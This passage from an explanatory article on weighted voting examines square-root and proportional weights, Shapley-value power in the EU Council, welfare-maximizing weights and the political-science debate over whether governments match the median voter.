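| 0.01 | 3.98 |

Even a shared influence a hundredth as large as the differences between individuals makes the fair weights almost proportional to population. Likewise, in simulations with American states and European Union countries, square-root weights were close to the best possible when citizens were independent, but not once countries differed even slightly.

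This makes the square-root rule hard to defend for unions of nations. If citizens were interchangeable, nobody could object to redrawing the borders to give every district the same population, and there would be no need to choose weights. Communities keep unequal districts mostly because the people in each have something in common, which is the argument for proportional weights. Kurz and colleagues still do not recommend one rule for the European Union, but suggest that it could use square-root weights for issues that divide every country in a similar way, perhaps competition policy, and proportional weights for issues like fishing, where countries' interests differ.

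One citizen's influence is small, but Kurz and colleagues argue that its exact size can still matter, because a community may value equality for its own sake and because politicians direct money and attention to the places most likely to decide an outcome. The second reason concerns whole districts, whose chances of deciding an outcome are not small.

### Weight and power in the Council of the European Union

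In the Council of the European Union, each government casts votes for its whole country. Under the Treaty of Nice, Germany had 15.9 percent of the population and 8.2 percent of the votes, while Malta had 0.1 percent of the population and 0.9 percent of the votes. Kurz and colleagues fitted a curve to all the countries and found that votes grew roughly with population to the power of 0.48, almost exactly a square root. During the negotiations for the Treaty of Lisbon, Poland's leaders argued for a square-root rule. The treaty instead adopted a system closer to proportional, though members could still invoke the old rules until 2017.

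Even when the goal is proportional influence, proportional weights may not achieve it, because each country's delegate casts all of its votes as a block. Suppose four countries have 42, 25, 24 and 9 percent of a union's population, and voting weights to match. The largest country has a majority with any one partner, while the other three can win without it only if they all agree. The three smaller countries therefore have the same power, although one has almost three times the population of another.

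Game theorists measure this kind of power with the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. If delegates join a coalition one at a time in random order, a delegate's Shapley value is the chance that their arrival turns it into a winning coalition.

| Population | Power with weights of 42, 25, 24, 9 | Power with weights of 40, 25, 25, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 50% | 41.7% |
| 25% | 16.7% | 25% |
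| 24% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 9% | 16.7% | 8.3% |

A small change in the weights brings delegates' power much closer to being proportional to population. In *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2016) prove that if citizens within each district are similar enough, they have approximately equal influence when delegates' Shapley values, rather than their weights, are proportional to population. This holds for simple majority and for higher thresholds. With a higher threshold, the deciding delegate is the least enthusiastic one whose support a change needs.

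In a test of the rule on the 28 countries then in the European Union, weights based on the Shapley value came closer to equal influence than weights based on population, regardless of how similar people within each country were. The advantage was larger at the Treaty of Nice's threshold of about 74 percent than at simple majority.

Sometimes no weights work well. Robert Nozick noticed in 1968 that this happens under simple majority rule when an odd number of districts have equal populations and one more district is smaller. If the small district's delegate has the same weight as the others, the district has too much power. With any lower weight, it has none, because the other delegates can't tie and the side with most of them always wins.

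### Weights for the largest total gain

A community could aim for the largest total welfare instead of equal influence. For yes-or-no decisions, Barberà and Jackson showed that weights should then follow each district's stakes. Maaser and Napel (2014), in *The Mean Voter, the Median Voter, and Welfare-Maximizing Voting Weights*, study decisions on a scale. They assume that everyone's loss depends in the same way on the distance between the decision and their preferred position, and they compare weights equal to the population raised to some power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives every delegate the same weight, 0.5 gives square-root weights, and 1 gives proportional weights.

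The answer depends on the kind of loss, even if everyone in each district agrees. Suppose a district of 16 people wants 0, three districts with four people each want 2, 4 and 6 respectively, and a district of one person wants 10.

| Weights | Outcome | Total distance | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 86 | 324 |
| Square root | 2 | 64 | **208** |
| Proportional | 0 | **58** | 324 |

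When districts are unanimous, proportional weights always produce the median of the whole population, which minimizes total distance, because each delegate's weight represents that many people with the same preference. With squared losses, the best outcome is the mean, which is 2 here, but proportional weights let the largest district decide the outcome alone. Giving large districts less than proportional weight often moves the outcome towards the mean, though it makes no difference when opinion is symmetric.

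Maaser and Napel couldn't solve the general case with algebra, so they simulated it. They created 20 unions of 25 districts, with district populations following various patterns, and for each union drew every citizen's position at random a million times. They recorded which power gave the highest average welfare. In the last column, positions varied eight times as much between districts as within them.

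| Loss | Best power, independent citizens | Best power, similar citizens within districts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.43 to 0.65 | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Squared distance | 0.44 to 0.65 | 0.47 to 0.68 |

With independent citizens, the square root was close to the best choice for both kinds of loss. The values farthest from 0.5 came from unions whose districts had nearly equal populations, where the choice of power hardly matters. With similar citizens, nearly proportional weights were best for plain distance, but weights near the square root were still best for squared distance. The best power was somewhat higher, between 0.55 and 0.68, when a few districts were much larger than the rest.

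In a simulation of the 27 countries in the European Union in 2010, with loss measured by plain distance, the best power rose quickly towards 1 as countries became more distinct. The simulation used a simple majority, unlike the Council. Maaser and Napel concede that total welfare is a less convincing guide to the weights if the recommendation changes with the assumed loss.

The case for square-root weights in a union of distinct nations therefore rests on welfare, not on equal influence, and it holds only if people's losses grow faster than the distance between the decision and what they wanted. Koriyama and co-authors concluded in 2013 that weights for yes-or-no decisions should also grow more slowly than population if each additional decision that goes a person's way matters less to that person.

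A community may care less about welfare than about getting the result a referendum would have produced. Maaser and Napel (2012), in *A note on the direct democracy deficit in two-tier voting*, measure the gap between the assembly's outcome and the median of the whole population. When loss is measured by plain distance, closing this gap is the same problem as maximizing welfare, and the best weights again change from square-root to proportional as districts become more distinct. *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (2025) treats the referendum standard for councils in general and notes that it can't be applied without a model of how the population votes. Choosing weights therefore always requires a guess about how alike the members of a district are.

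### Do governments match the median voter?

These models assume that each delegate holds the median position in their district. Political scientists have tested whether real governments end up near the median voter, a match they call *congruence*. Two candidates competing for votes have a reason to move toward the median voter, but in most democracies several parties compete and no party wins a majority alone.

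McDonald, Mendes and Budge (2004), in *What Are Elections For?*, argue that elections can produce congruence anyway. Suppose three parties at 2, 5 and 8 on a left-right scale win 40, 25 and 35 percent of both the votes and the seats. The median voter supports the party at 5, which is also in the middle of parliament. Since neither of the other parties has a majority alone, the middle party can obtain policies close to its own position, although three quarters of the voters chose someone else. McDonald and colleagues call this the median mandate. McDonald and Budge (2005), in *Elections, parties, democracy*, tested it on 21 democracies, with data starting in 1950, and found support for it.

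The main dispute is about how to locate the median voter. McDonald and Budge's method relies on the parties' positions and vote shares. A simple version assumes that everyone votes for the nearest party. In the example, this places 40 percent of voters below 3.5, the midpoint between the first two parties, and 25 percent between 3.5 and 6.5. If those 25 percent are evenly spread, the median is 4.7. If all three parties then move right by 1 and everyone votes as before, the estimated median rises to 5.7, although no voter has changed their mind. Because governments are made up of the same parties, the estimate can move with them, so the method itself may produce some of the match between governments and the median voter.

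Warwick (2010) instead used opinion surveys in which people place themselves on the left-right scale. He concluded that governing looks more like a choice between distinct alternatives than like conformity to the median. *Representation as a median mandate*, a 2012 reply, questioned whether his alternative account adds much to the theory. In *The Ideological Congruence Illusion*, Warwick (2016) analyzed election surveys from many countries and argued that qualities unrelated to policy, which political scientists call valence, strongly influence election results. If voters think the left-wing party is more competent, they may elect a government well to the left of the median.

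Electoral systems might also affect congruence. In *Ideological Congruence and Electoral Institutions* (2010), Matt Golder and Jacek Stramski challenged researchers' long-held belief that proportional representation, which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes, brings governments closer to citizens than majoritarian systems do. They also proposed a measure that compares all citizens with all legislators, instead of one median with one government.

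One way to measure how well an assembly reflects its community is to line up the members and the delegates by position, match them in order, and average the distances. In the nine-member example, each delegate has three matches. Delegates at 2, 2 and 9 are on average 1.67 units from their matches. With the other borders, the delegates are at 1, 8 and 9 and the average distance is 0.89, so that assembly reflects the community better.

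Using survey data from many countries, Golder and Stramski found that proportional systems have more representative legislatures, but not governments that are substantially closer to citizens. A legislature can mirror the population even if the governing parties come mostly from one side. *Re-evaluating the relationship between electoral rules and ideological congruence* (Golder and Lloyd, 2013) reports that the political scientist G. Bingham Powell defended the older view, that proportional systems produce governments closer to citizens, by arguing that the contrary results came from an unusual decade.

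Lindvall, Rueda and Zhai (2023) found that parties usually move towards the median voter when that voter's views are clear to them, and otherwise promote the policies they favour themselves. The pattern appeared in two-party systems and among the large parties of multi-party systems. This fits the theory that candidates can converge on the median only if they know where it is.

### Congruence and total welfare

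*Jettisoning Illusions About the Median Mandate* links the median mandate thesis to the idea that policy should correspond to the "equally weighted felt interests of citizens". A government at the median meets that standard in one sense, because every citizen counts once in finding the median. But it minimizes citizens' total loss only if each unit of distance from the government's position means the same loss for everyone, and surveys of left-right positions don't show whether that is true.

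A close match also doesn't mean that citizens are satisfied. If 101 people all want 5, a government at 5 gives everyone what they want. If 50 want 0, one wants 5 and 50 want 10, a government at 5 is still at the median, but 100 of the 101 people are 5 units away.

Averaging over time can hide losses as well. Suppose five citizens want 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and governments alternate between 3 and 7. The average policy is 5, which matches the median, but the citizens' total distance from policy is 10 under every government, compared with 6 if policy had stayed at 5. If losses are squared distances, the total is 30 under every government, compared with 10 at 5. A study of total welfare would therefore have to measure each citizen's distance from each government's policy and assume how much welfare is lost at each distance.

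A government far from the median can even be better for total welfare. In the community of nine, a government at the mean of 5.56 would be more than 2 units from the median of 8, and most members would vote to replace it with one at 8. But the members' total squared loss would be smaller at the mean than at the median.
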